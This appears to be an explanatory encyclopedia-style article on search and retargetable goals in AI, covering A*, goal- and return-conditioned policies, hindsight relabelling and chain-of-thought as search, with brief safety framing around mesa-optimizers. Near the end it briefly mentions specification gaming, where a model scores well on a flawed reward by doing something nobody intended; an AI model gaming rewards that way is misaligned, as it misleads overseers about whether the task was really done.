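# Language models and agent scaffolds as search that instructions can retarget

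## What search is and what it means to retarget it

In artificial intelligence, a search process takes a problem or goal and returns a plan or answer that scores well on it. Retargeting the process means giving it a different goal, which it then works towards instead. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are easy to retarget in this everyday sense because anyone can change the request. Programs that call a language model in a loop and keep whatever scores best on a test are also easy to retarget, because a programmer can change the test. Retargeting matters for AI safety because people can correct a goal that they can find and replace. It is less clear how much a goal typed into a prompt has in common with a goal somewhere inside the network.

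Suppose a model gets two requests to plan a route for a van in Paris with parcels for London, Brussels and Lyon. Both messages list the same roads, ferry times and tolls, but one asks for the plan that delivers everything soonest and the other asks for the cheapest plan. The model returns a motorway route for the first and a slower, toll-free route for the second. The network's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, are identical in both runs. Its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads and writes, differ because it computes them from the message. The goal is in the text of the request, and perhaps also in the activations that the text produces, but it changes the route only because the weights make the model respond to the word "cheapest".

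### A goal goes in and a plan comes out

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines general-purpose search by what it takes in and what it gives back. A problem or goal from a fairly broad range goes in, and a plan comes out that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. In symbols, the process is a map

S(u, x) = p

where x is the situation, p is the plan, and u is the goal, treated as a function that gives plans a score. The process is doing its job if u(p, x) is high. Nothing about the inner workings of S enters into that check. Retargeting means replacing u with another goal u′ while S stays as it was, and it has worked if the new plan scores well on u′. In the delivery example x is the list of roads and parcels, and u goes from speed to cost.

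Wentworth's definition doesn't require the process to solve every problem, which would be computationally infeasible. It covers only the planning part of problem-solving, not gathering information, building a model of the world or carrying out the plan.

Researchers in automated planning have long used a stricter version of the same map, in which a plan is a sequence of legal actions leading from a starting state to a state that meets the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models such problems as text. One file describes the world (trucks can drive between connected cities, say), and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, such as getting a package from Paris to London. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly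 generated problems in eight domains, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The problems cover a decent range of goals, and anyone can retarget the model by editing the goal line. Its performance was uneven, though. In a domain called Rovers, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while LAMA, a conventional planner, solved 34.

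One commenter under Wentworth's post thought the definition too wide. It seems to include matrix inversion, which solves any least-squares problem (such as fitting a line to data) by a fixed formula, and the commenter would reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals. This seems right about mechanism. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes a training method that can yield near-perfect policies for a whole planning domain, and these policies need no search when they run. Such a policy accepts new goals much as a planner does, and an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell the two apart. Whether a system searches when it runs is therefore a separate question from whether it accepts new goals.

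A system can search without being general. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) presents a network that runs A*, a classic route-finding algorithm, on one fixed graph. Its weights encode the valid steps for that graph, start and destination, so changing the destination requires compiling new weights. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) judges how retargetable a system is by whether a tiny change is enough to give it a new target, and by that test this network would count as hard to retarget. A robot that carries a vase to one spot can be made to carry it to another by changing a few memory registers, but no comparably small change makes a ball in a valley come to rest somewhere else. A tree falls in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

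### Searching without trying everything

Wentworth wrote the post because many people who heard the word "search" pictured what he calls babble and prune, which means repeatedly generating whole candidate plans, scoring them and discarding the bad ones. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four options at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ plans, about 1.1 trillion.

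A person planning a trip to the grocery store instead works through a few constraints, tightest first. Free time is scarce, so the planner starts with the calendar, which rules out most plans. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a slot at the end of the day. There are plenty of stores, so the planner can then pick one near wherever they will be. They leave details such as the exact route for later, so no complete plan exists until near the end.

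A* does something similar on a map. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle it builds up routes to places in between, such as San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland. It keeps a list of the places it has reached and gives each one a number,

f = g + h

where g is the distance driven so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. At each step it takes the place with the smallest f, adds that place's neighbours to the list, and carries on until it takes Seattle itself. Suppose the list holds Las Vegas, 270 miles from Los Angeles by road and roughly 870 from Seattle in a straight line, and Sacramento, 385 miles by road with roughly 600 to go. Las Vegas gets 1,140 and Sacramento 985, so A* extends the Sacramento route, although Las Vegas is closer to the start. If h never overestimates, the route that comes out is a shortest one.

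Finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento is the same kind of problem as finding one from Los Angeles to Seattle, so a retargetable search can solve the longer problem by calling itself on the pieces. Wentworth considers this a large part of why retargetability is useful. One search can therefore have many goals at once, most of them temporary. This complicates the proposal in Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) to align an AI system by overwriting the goal of its internal search. In the discussion there, Wentworth specifies that only the outermost goal should change, leaving the search free to set subgoals under it.

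Another commenter pointed out that chess players do sometimes babble, running through moves one by one. Wentworth replied that this is fine once the problem is small, since most of the work is in shrinking it. The same applies to programs that sample hundreds of answers from a language model and keep the best. The samples are far from random, so the model has already narrowed the possibilities a good deal before anything scores them.

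### Heuristics, and how well they survive a change of goal

The estimate h is a heuristic, a quick-to-compute guide to which parts of the problem deserve attention. Heuristics are specialised; straight-line distance, for example, doesn't help with moderating an online debate. This is a problem for the idea of general-purpose search, because a search that had to learn a new set of heuristics from scratch for every new goal would not really be general. Wentworth gives two answers to this problem.

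General methods for producing heuristics exist, and the best understood is problem relaxation. It ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze without walls, for example, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length is a usable h for the real maze. It can't overestimate, because putting the walls back can't make the path shorter. In the grocery example, the planner ignores everything except time. Automated planners routinely work this way. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) notes that the strongest heuristics guaranteed never to overestimate are ones that a program derives from the individual problem it is solving, with no prior knowledge of the domain.

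The other answer is that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. If someone has a full calendar, it helps to pick the time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a film. According to Wentworth, this is because an environment has stable constraints, such as physical law, money and hours in the day, and the same few tend to limit what is possible whatever the goal is.

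Road navigation supports this, although changing the cost function takes more recomputation than changing the destination. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey, describes a version of A* that picks a few landmarks and builds a table of distances between each of them and every junction on the map. If a junction is 500 km from a landmark and the destination is 380 km from the same landmark, then on two-way roads the junction and the destination must be at least 120 km apart. The same table gives such a bound for any pair of endpoints, but it doesn't help find the cheapest route because it holds only distances. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) covers a design that avoids this problem. A slow step prepares the layout of the road network, and a fast step adds the cost function. A new cost function requires rerunning only the fast step, and a new destination requires rerunning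 neither. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) keeps the same division.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write heuristics as Python code, with 25 candidates for each planning domain, and kept the candidate that solved the most training problems. The chosen program then guided the search on unseen problems with new starting states and new goals. Many of these problems were far larger than those used in training (up to 488 blocks in a block-stacking domain, compared with at most 29 in training). The heuristics from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test problems, while a standard general-purpose heuristic solved 243 in the same planner. One heuristic can therefore guide the search toward many different goals in a domain, but those goals all have the same form.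 The heuristic's formula stays the same across problems and takes the goal as an argument, so it estimates the distance to whichever goal the problem specifies.

Retargeting search to a different kind of goal is harder. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with highly tuned estimates of who is winning. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, the search procedure would still run, but the estimates would no longer help and its stored tables of endgame results would need recomputing. The environment-based heuristics would survive because the rules of chess haven't changed, but they may be a small part of what makes a system as specialised as Stockfish good.

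### The parts of a language-model system

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}), and the first phase of training adjusts the network's weights to make real text probable. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly runs the network, picks a next token and appends it to the text. The prompt is the text the program starts with, which includes the user's request, any documents and usually some standing instructions from the developer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) also describes the model as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, where the state is the text so far and the action is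 the next token. In both descriptions, a goal in the prompt reaches the model as text, like everything else it reads.

Chain-of-thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the ones after it, so the text can hold partial results, a subgoal or the record of a failed attempt. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains-of-thought. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question, with and without chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought helped with local questions, such as whether an action is legal and what state it leads to. It helped much less with questions about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any plan reaches the goal.

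A scaffold, or harness, is ordinary program code around a model. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, describe it as a procedure that leaves the model fixed, calls it many times, stores information between calls and uses earlier answers to choose later queries. In one of their experiments, the code runs A* on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target square. The code keeps the list of open positions and computes h, the distance from the box to the target, and it uses a small model only to shortlist two moves at each position. They then trained models of the same size on transcripts of the scaffold's runs, and these models did worse than the scaffold. On competition mathematics, a scaffold making 85 calls to a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 43.6% accuracy, while the same model, trained on the transcripts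 and answering in one pass, levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. For the smaller model, at least, the code was doing some of the searching, and that part didn't fit into the weights.

A scaffold's effect may depend on who keeps the records. Huang and colleagues also tested a scaffold, but theirs told the model to maintain its own files of open positions, visited positions and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could operate it, overall accuracy was no better than with chain-of-thought. The models and tasks differ from those of Gai and colleagues, so the comparison is loose.

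In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores each final result, and the training algorithm makes the token choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader might compare a final number with the known answer or run a program against its tests. It doesn't score the intermediate steps, so training reinforces any route to a rewarded answer. This training is itself a search over possible weights, with the reward as its target. When people later use the model, they supply a prompt and the model runs on the weights that training produced, normally without the reward function.

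### Where a target can sit

A search's target is whatever defines success. It is external if someone can replace it by changing an input or a component outside the network, without directly editing weights or activations. The activations will then change, as they did in the delivery example, but only as a consequence. An internal target is held inside the network, so to replace it someone would have to find the variable that holds the goal and overwrite it.

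| Place | Example | How someone replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Find the cheapest plan", in a prompt | Edit the sentence |
| Evaluator | Tests that score candidate programs | Swap the tests |
| Conditioning input | A requested total reward, fed to a network trained to act accordingly | Feed in another number |
| Activations | A pattern that represents the current goal while the network runs | Find the pattern and overwrite it |
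| Weights | The aim of a network trained only to win at chess | Retrain the network or edit its weights |

A search target can be external, in instructions, evaluators or conditioning inputs, or internal, in activations or weights. One system can have targets in several of these places. *SIA* (2026) breaks an agent down into a language model, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), code that handles tools, code that extracts the answer, and a grader. The prompt and the grader can each specify a goal, and the two goals can differ. If the grader is a language model, its target is partly in another prompt.

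The target is harder to identify in the internal cases. A mesa-optimizer, a learned system that searches for outputs scoring high on an objective represented within it, would by definition contain a target. But a network can also be good at one thing without containing an explicit target. In a chess network trained only to win, the aim may be spread across everything it has learned about good positions, leaving no single place to write a new one.

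## Policies that take the goal as an input

The simplest way to make a network retargetable is to give it a second input, so that it reads the goal alongside the situation. The result is a goal-conditioned policy,

π(a | s, g)

which is the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. For a robot arm, s might be the positions of the joints and of a box, and g the place where the box should end up. Anyone can retarget the policy by feeding in a different g, and the weights stay as they were. It doesn't need to search when it runs. One pass through the network turns the two inputs into an action, because training has already worked out which actions suit which goals.

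### One value function for many goals

Many reinforcement learning systems choose actions with the help of a value function V(s), an estimate of the total reward still to come from state s. An ordinary value function covers a single goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, added the goal as an input:

V(s, g; θ) ≈ V*_g(s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and V*_g(s) is the reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from state s if the reward were for reaching g. The function Q(s, a, g; θ) estimates the same quantity after a particular action a. The agent can then use Q as a policy by taking the action with the highest value for the current goal. In a maze with four possible moves, the agent compares four numbers without looking ahead.

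Learning one function for all goals helps because nearby goals have similar values. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a maze of four rooms, using only goals in three of them, and an agent following its values could also reach goals in the fourth. This depended on states and goals sharing the same encoding, and on the training having already covered the fourth room's squares as states. Every goal in that experiment was a place, so the network could not take a goal such as finding the route with the fewest turns.

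*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines a goal more broadly, as a vector that the policy takes as input, a reward function that scores states, and a rule for how long the goal stays in force. The policy needs only the vector when it runs. It learns which behavior the vector calls for during training, when the matching reward function defines success.

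### Learning from the goal that the agent did reach

Goal-conditioned policies are hard to train when success is rare. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a particular pattern of bits, and the reward is −1 per step until the row matches the goal. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, so an untrained policy will practically never reach the goal and will have nothing to learn from.

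Their solution is to pretend afterwards that the agent had been aiming for wherever it ended up. Suppose the row has four bits, starts at 0000 and should become 1111, but the agent flips the first and third bits and stops at 1010. Training then goes as follows.

1. The program runs the current policy with the goal 1111 as its input and records each state and action.
2. It scores every step against 1111 and stores the steps with that goal attached. They all get −1.
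3. It picks a goal that the episode did achieve, in the simplest version the final state, 1010. It scores the same steps again, and the last one now counts as reaching the target.
4. It stores this second copy with 1010 in the goal slot and trains the network on a random mix of both kinds.

Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do to the bits. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy wouldn't have taken. The program must also be able to compute the reward for any state and goal, and to find, for each state, a goal that it satisfies. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabelling, and for 50 bits with it. The method was also used to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, and the policies then worked on a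 physical robot.

### Asking for a score

The goal input can also be a number. *RvS* (2021) uses one form, π(a | s, ω), for both kinds of policy, where the outcome ω is either a state to reach or an amount of reward to collect. A policy given an amount of reward is called return-conditioned, because the return is the total reward over a stretch of time.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed training agents to take the desired reward as an input and predict the action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning predicts reward from actions. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built working agents that take commands of the form "get return R within the next T steps". When there are few states and actions, the probability of each action can be found by counting all the recorded stretches that began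 in the current state, lasted T steps and earned R, and calculating the share that began with that action.

In a small example, one action from the starting state gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only available move gives a reward of -1. Another action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A command to get 1 in one step produces the second action, and a command to get 1 in two steps produces the first. When there are too many states and commands to tabulate, a neural network replaces the counting. Its training examples come from hindsight, since every recorded stretch of behavior is a correct demonstration of how to get the reward it got.

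The Decision Transformer of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, uses the same kind of network as a language model. It reads an episode as a sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where each R is the reward still to come in that episode, and it learns to predict the actions. To use it, someone fills in the first R with the return they want. If they ask for 90 and the first action earns 20, the program enters 70 as the next R. On nine standard datasets of simulated walking and running, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100, it averaged 74.7. A strong conventional method averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of the data averaged 46.4.

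Much of this gain seems to come from picking out the good part of the data. Chen and colleagues also imitated only the best-scoring fraction of the episodes, and in most environments the Decision Transformer did about as well as imitation with the best choice of fraction. The choice of data also affects how retargetable the policy is. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring episodes for training, and they warn that the trained agent may not reliably produce low returns on request, since low-return episodes appeared only early in training.

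### Why asking is not optimizing

A return-conditioned policy reproduces the actions that accompanied the requested return in its data, and these may not be the actions with the highest average return. Suppose action A always gives a return of 5, while action B gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If the data holds 5,000 choices of each action, about 500 choices of B have a return of 10, and no choice of A does. A policy asked for a return of 10 will therefore always pick B, even though B's average return is only 1.

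| Return requested | Action chosen | Average return earned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | B | 1 |
| 5 | A | 5 |
| 0 | B | 1 |

An optimizer would compare the averages, 5 for A and 1 for B, and pick A. The return-conditioned policy answers another question, namely which action someone probably took, given that they ended up with 10. Its answer is correct, and more data won't change it. As Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show, a perfectly trained policy of this kind is

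π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

where β is whatever policy produced the data. The formula takes the old behaviour and gives more weight to actions that often led to exactly R. Nothing in it compares average returns.

In the table, asking for 5 solves the problem, but sometimes no request does. The following example adds numbers to one from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. A good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one returns 1 with probability 0.1, but only 10% of the records in the data use the good action. Successes with the good action make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the records, and successes with the bad action also make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. When asked for 1, the policy therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and asking for 0 gives an even lower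 average.

### When it works, and how to repair it

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioning works under three conditions. The requested return must turn up in the data with at least some probability α from every starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that each action has its usual result except with a small probability ε. And the request must go down by whatever the agent has already earned, as it does in the Decision Transformer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

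ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

With no randomness, ε is 0, and a policy asked for the best achievable return will get it. For the gamble between A and B, with payoffs divided by 10, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible payoff is 1.

Even without randomness, meeting the first condition can require a lot of data. In one deterministic example, the amount needed grows about tenfold for every two extra steps. These policies need so much data because they learn from whole episodes. Suppose one recorded trip has a fast first half and a slow second half, and another trip through the same midpoint has the reverse. A conventional method based on dynamic programming, which works out values one step at a time, can join the two fast halves. A return-conditioned policy generally can't, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls this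 the central limitation of the approach. Chen and colleagues did get shortest paths through a small graph after training only on random walks, but random walks in a small graph probably include many short paths.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that a policy of this kind can reliably meet a request exactly when knowing that an episode met it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 10 in the gamble doesn't satisfy this condition, because it reveals that B had a lucky outcome.

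Their repair, ESPER, first trains a network to sort the recorded episodes into clusters, penalising it if the cluster label helps to predict the environment's chance outcomes. It then averages the returns in each cluster and trains a policy on those averages instead of the episodes' actual returns. In the gamble, the episodes with A would form one cluster, labelled 5, and the episodes with B would form another, labelled 1. A request for 5 would then produce A, and no episode would be labelled 10.

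Paster and colleagues tested this on three tasks where the best possible average score was 1. On a gambling task much like the one above, ordinary return-conditioning scored −0.02 at best and ESPER scored 1.0. On Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, return-conditioning scored 0.80 and ESPER 0.99. On the number puzzle 2048, they scored 0.57 and 0.81.

Schmidhuber had already suggested in the original proposal asking for expected reward in random environments. He also noted that when chance affects the next state as well as the reward, estimating those expectations can require dynamic programming, which brings back much of conventional reinforcement learning. Even with the repaired labels, a person or another program still has to find out that 5 is the best return to ask for, which is itself a small optimization.

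### Competence at many goals implies a model of the world

A policy that can reach many different goals must contain a lot of information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that every state can be reached from every other, that at least two actions are available, and that the rules don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy whose chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

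Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem says that, for n above 1, someone who can only query the policy can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps.

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose it will try action a in state s 100 times. It can succeed either by getting s′ at most r times or by getting s′ more than r times, and its choice of action shows which one it is aiming for. When r is low, a competent agent aims for "more than r", and as r rises it eventually switches. If it switches at around r = 30, the probability of getting s′ must be about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities, which the paper calls a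 world model.

Uniform competence at every goal is a strong assumption. However, in experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) weakens the assumption by giving a separate guarantee for each transition, based only on how well the agent does at goals that test that transition. Longer goals seem essential, because Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must meet on its next step, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

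None of this shows that the agent searches. An enormous table listing the best action for every situation and every goal up to some length would also meet the theorem's conditions. The same questions would recover the same world model from it, but using the table only involves looking up a row. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A network much smaller than the table might well store a model once and compute answers from it, because that takes less space. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require looking inside a network.

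### How well a language model fits the form

An instructed language model looks like a goal-conditioned policy with an unusually wide choice of goals, but the standard notation has no separate term g for the goal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) and *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) both treat the whole prompt as part of the state. To recover π(a | s, g), a reader has to split the prompt into goal and state. In the delivery example, "cheapest" would be g and the list of roads would belong to s. Because the set-up doesn't keep the goal separate, a sentence in an attached document could also act as a goal.

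Goals in free text also lack a formula for checking whether a state satisfies them, which hindsight relabelling needs. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses language models as the judges. In one example, an agent checks seven suppliers and ends up with one just above the price limit. The run fails its task but is a sound demonstration of comparing suppliers. AgentHER lists what a failed run achieved, has one model write a request that the run would satisfy, and normally keeps the pair only if a second model agrees that they match. Models fine-tuned with these pairs outperformed models fine-tuned on successful runs alone by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on held-out web tasks and by 7.6 to 11.4 points on tasks that involve calling software tools. On the web tasks, they also outperformed models trained on the same failures without relabelling by 12 to 13 points, so the gain comes largely from matching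 each run to a request it fulfils.

AgentHER may still have the gambling problem. Paster and colleagues point out that final states, like returns, often depend on luck, and that when they do, imitating the episodes that reached them is unreliable. Ding's judges check whether a run satisfies the new request, but not whether the same actions would satisfy it again.

Other recent work uses hindsight in different places. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robot controllers that take images and a written instruction. The method identifies what the robot actually accomplished and credits the attempt to an instruction that matches, so the robot can learn from attempts that made no progress on the original one. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) adds relabelled runs to a written knowledge base, which raised success rates on all the benchmarks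 tested. *RELACE* (2026) shows a model the final outcome of a run and measures how much this changes the likelihood of each action it took. The change helps to decide which actions deserve credit, and the model never sees the outcome while it is acting.

A pretrained language model resembles a return-conditioned policy, because a request for an excellent proof produces whatever tended to follow such requests in the training data. (Another reading is that the prompt selects a persona, which the model then simulates.) Reinforcement learning changes this by training the model to maximise average reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. If the reward were the payout in the gamble, then with enough training and a weak penalty the model would learn to choose A. It would do so whatever return the prompt specified, unless the reward depended on the request. Optimising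 a fixed reward would therefore stop the gambling but also make the policy less retargetable. If the reward does depend on the request but measures success badly, the model can score well by doing something nobody intended, which is called specification gaming.

π(a | s, g) also describes only one action at a time, which for a language model is a single token. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering can propose an approach, find a fault in it and try another, while each token still comes from one pass through the same policy. The lack of search in a single step therefore doesn't rule out search across the whole text.

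## Chain-of-thought as a search process

A language model can search in writing if its text records what it has tried and what is left to try. The model writes down a possible step and compares the result with the goal. If the step reaches a dead end, the model can write out an earlier position again and continue from there, while the failed attempt stays in the text. The text then serves as the list of open positions that A* keeps. In the Sokoban scaffold described earlier, outside code kept that list, but in a chain-of-thought the model keeps it in its own text.

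### A number puzzle solved in writing

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee et al., 2024) used the puzzle to teach language models to search. In one of the paper's written searches, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. Each step replaces two numbers with one. A shortened version of the search follows.

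| What the text records | Its part in the search |
|---|---|
| Target 18; numbers 74, 24, 36, 44 | States the goal and the starting position |
| 74 − 44 = 30, leaving 24, 36, 30 | Proposes a first step |
| Four other first steps, such as 74 − 36 = 38, leaving 24, 44, 38 | Stores alternatives for later |
| Back to 24, 36, 30; then 36 − 24 = 12, leaving 30, 12 | Picks a stored position and extends it |
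| On to 24, 44, 38 and the other stored positions, with five steps tried from each | Leaves the first branch and tries the rest |
| Back to 30, 12 | Returns to an earlier point |
| 30 − 12 = 18 | Proposes another step |
| 18 equals 18 | Checks the result against the goal and stops |

The full text contains 31 arithmetic steps, and the solution uses three of them. After writing down 30 and 12, the search tries 24 more steps before returning to that pair, because this strategy explores all three-number positions before any two-number ones. It also passes over 24 and 6, which would also have given 18.

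The text doesn't include the heuristic that guides the search. The three-number positions are listed in order of how close their sums are to 18 (90, 106, 106, 130 and 130), but the sums never appear. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately wrote out the goal, the current position, the returns and the goal checks, but not the heuristic. A model trained on such text has to learn for itself which positions look promising.

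Conventional search programs generated the 500,000 training texts using 12 strategies, and only about 57% of the searches found a solution. Gandhi and colleagues trained one 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these searches and another on direct solutions to the same puzzles (for the one above, 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18). On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the model trained on direct solutions solved 25.73%, although the second model's training data contained many more correct solutions.

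The researchers had also kept a tenth of the possible targets out of the training data, and the pattern was similar on those. The model had therefore learned to read the target from the text and search for it, at least among whole numbers from 10 to 100. It didn't settle on any one program's strategy. The overlap between the positions it visited and those each program visited ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 would mean identical searches. After further training on its own successes, it solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 programs had solved. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) develops the method by working the steps of a correct solution into the model's own failed searches.

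### The part that written solutions leave out

Most text about hard problems contains the solution without the search. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, think this is why ordinary chain-of-thought, which imitates such text, breaks down on difficult mathematics. They picture the writing of a solution as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, the s's are the steps of the published solution and a is the answer. The z's are the thoughts that led there, including the false starts. The probability of a solution is then a sum over all the searches that could have produced it,

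P(s, a | q) = Σ_z P(s, a | z, q) · P(z | q)

and a model that has only ever seen q, s and a has to get from the question to the first step of the solution in one jump. Xiang and colleagues call the z's Meta Chain-of-Thought and propose training models to write them out.

Xiang and colleagues use the example of a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that pivots from point to point. The solution takes a few sentences, but only a handful of the about 600 contestants found it. It starts with a line that splits the points into roughly equal halves, and the reason for choosing that line becomes clear only later. According to Xiang and colleagues, the successful contestants experimented with the geometry first.

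To see whether reasoning models already write such searches, they read several models' traces on a single mathematics problem. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, repeatedly went back to the same points and repeated steps. Its trace looked much like one they had made by running a tree search with another model and writing out every position visited. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking instead solved the problem and then started again from the beginning. From o1's trace, they infer that its training probably included written-out searches, but they don't claim that it runs a tree search when it answers. A single problem is weak evidence for either conclusion.

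There is better evidence that practice at recovering from errors helps. Xiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a 124-million-parameter model trained on solutions containing wrong steps, each followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step. When wrong steps were inserted at a 50% rate, accuracy on hard problems rose from 78% to 94%.

### What happens when only the answer earns a reward

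A model can also pick up these habits without any demonstrations of them in its reasoning training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They applied outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. They prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format, and nothing graded the reasoning.

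Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's responses became much longer as it checked its work more and tried more alternative approaches. At one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one example it squares both sides of an equation twice, arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial, then starts over from the original equation. The full R1 model's training included more guidance, beginning with thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

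Training that rewards only the answers can still change the reasoning. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of problems and double-checks its work in half of them. If 15 of the 50 checked attempts succeed, but only 10 of the 50 unchecked ones, checked attempts average a reward of 0.30, compared with 0.25 overall. Training therefore makes checking more common, and it would do the same for any other habit that correlated with success, including one that didn't contribute to it.

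*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding answers can produce a step-by-step method in a simple case. The network receives a starting point and a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains, and it has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write down intermediate points, but the reward depends only on the final one. Many methods would earn full reward, including a long random walk up and down the correct chain, but training arrives at the direct method of following the links one by one.

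This works only if the training includes enough easy cases, where the starting point is near the end. Without them, even an exponentially long training run leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged, because the network almost never reaches the right answer by a route worth reinforcing. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network, but Ran-Milo and colleagues also found support for the result in experiments with ordinary language models on mathematics. On this account, reinforcement learning strengthens an ability the network already has to a small degree.

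### New ability or better selection

How far this holds for large models is in dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions of them by giving both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

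pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

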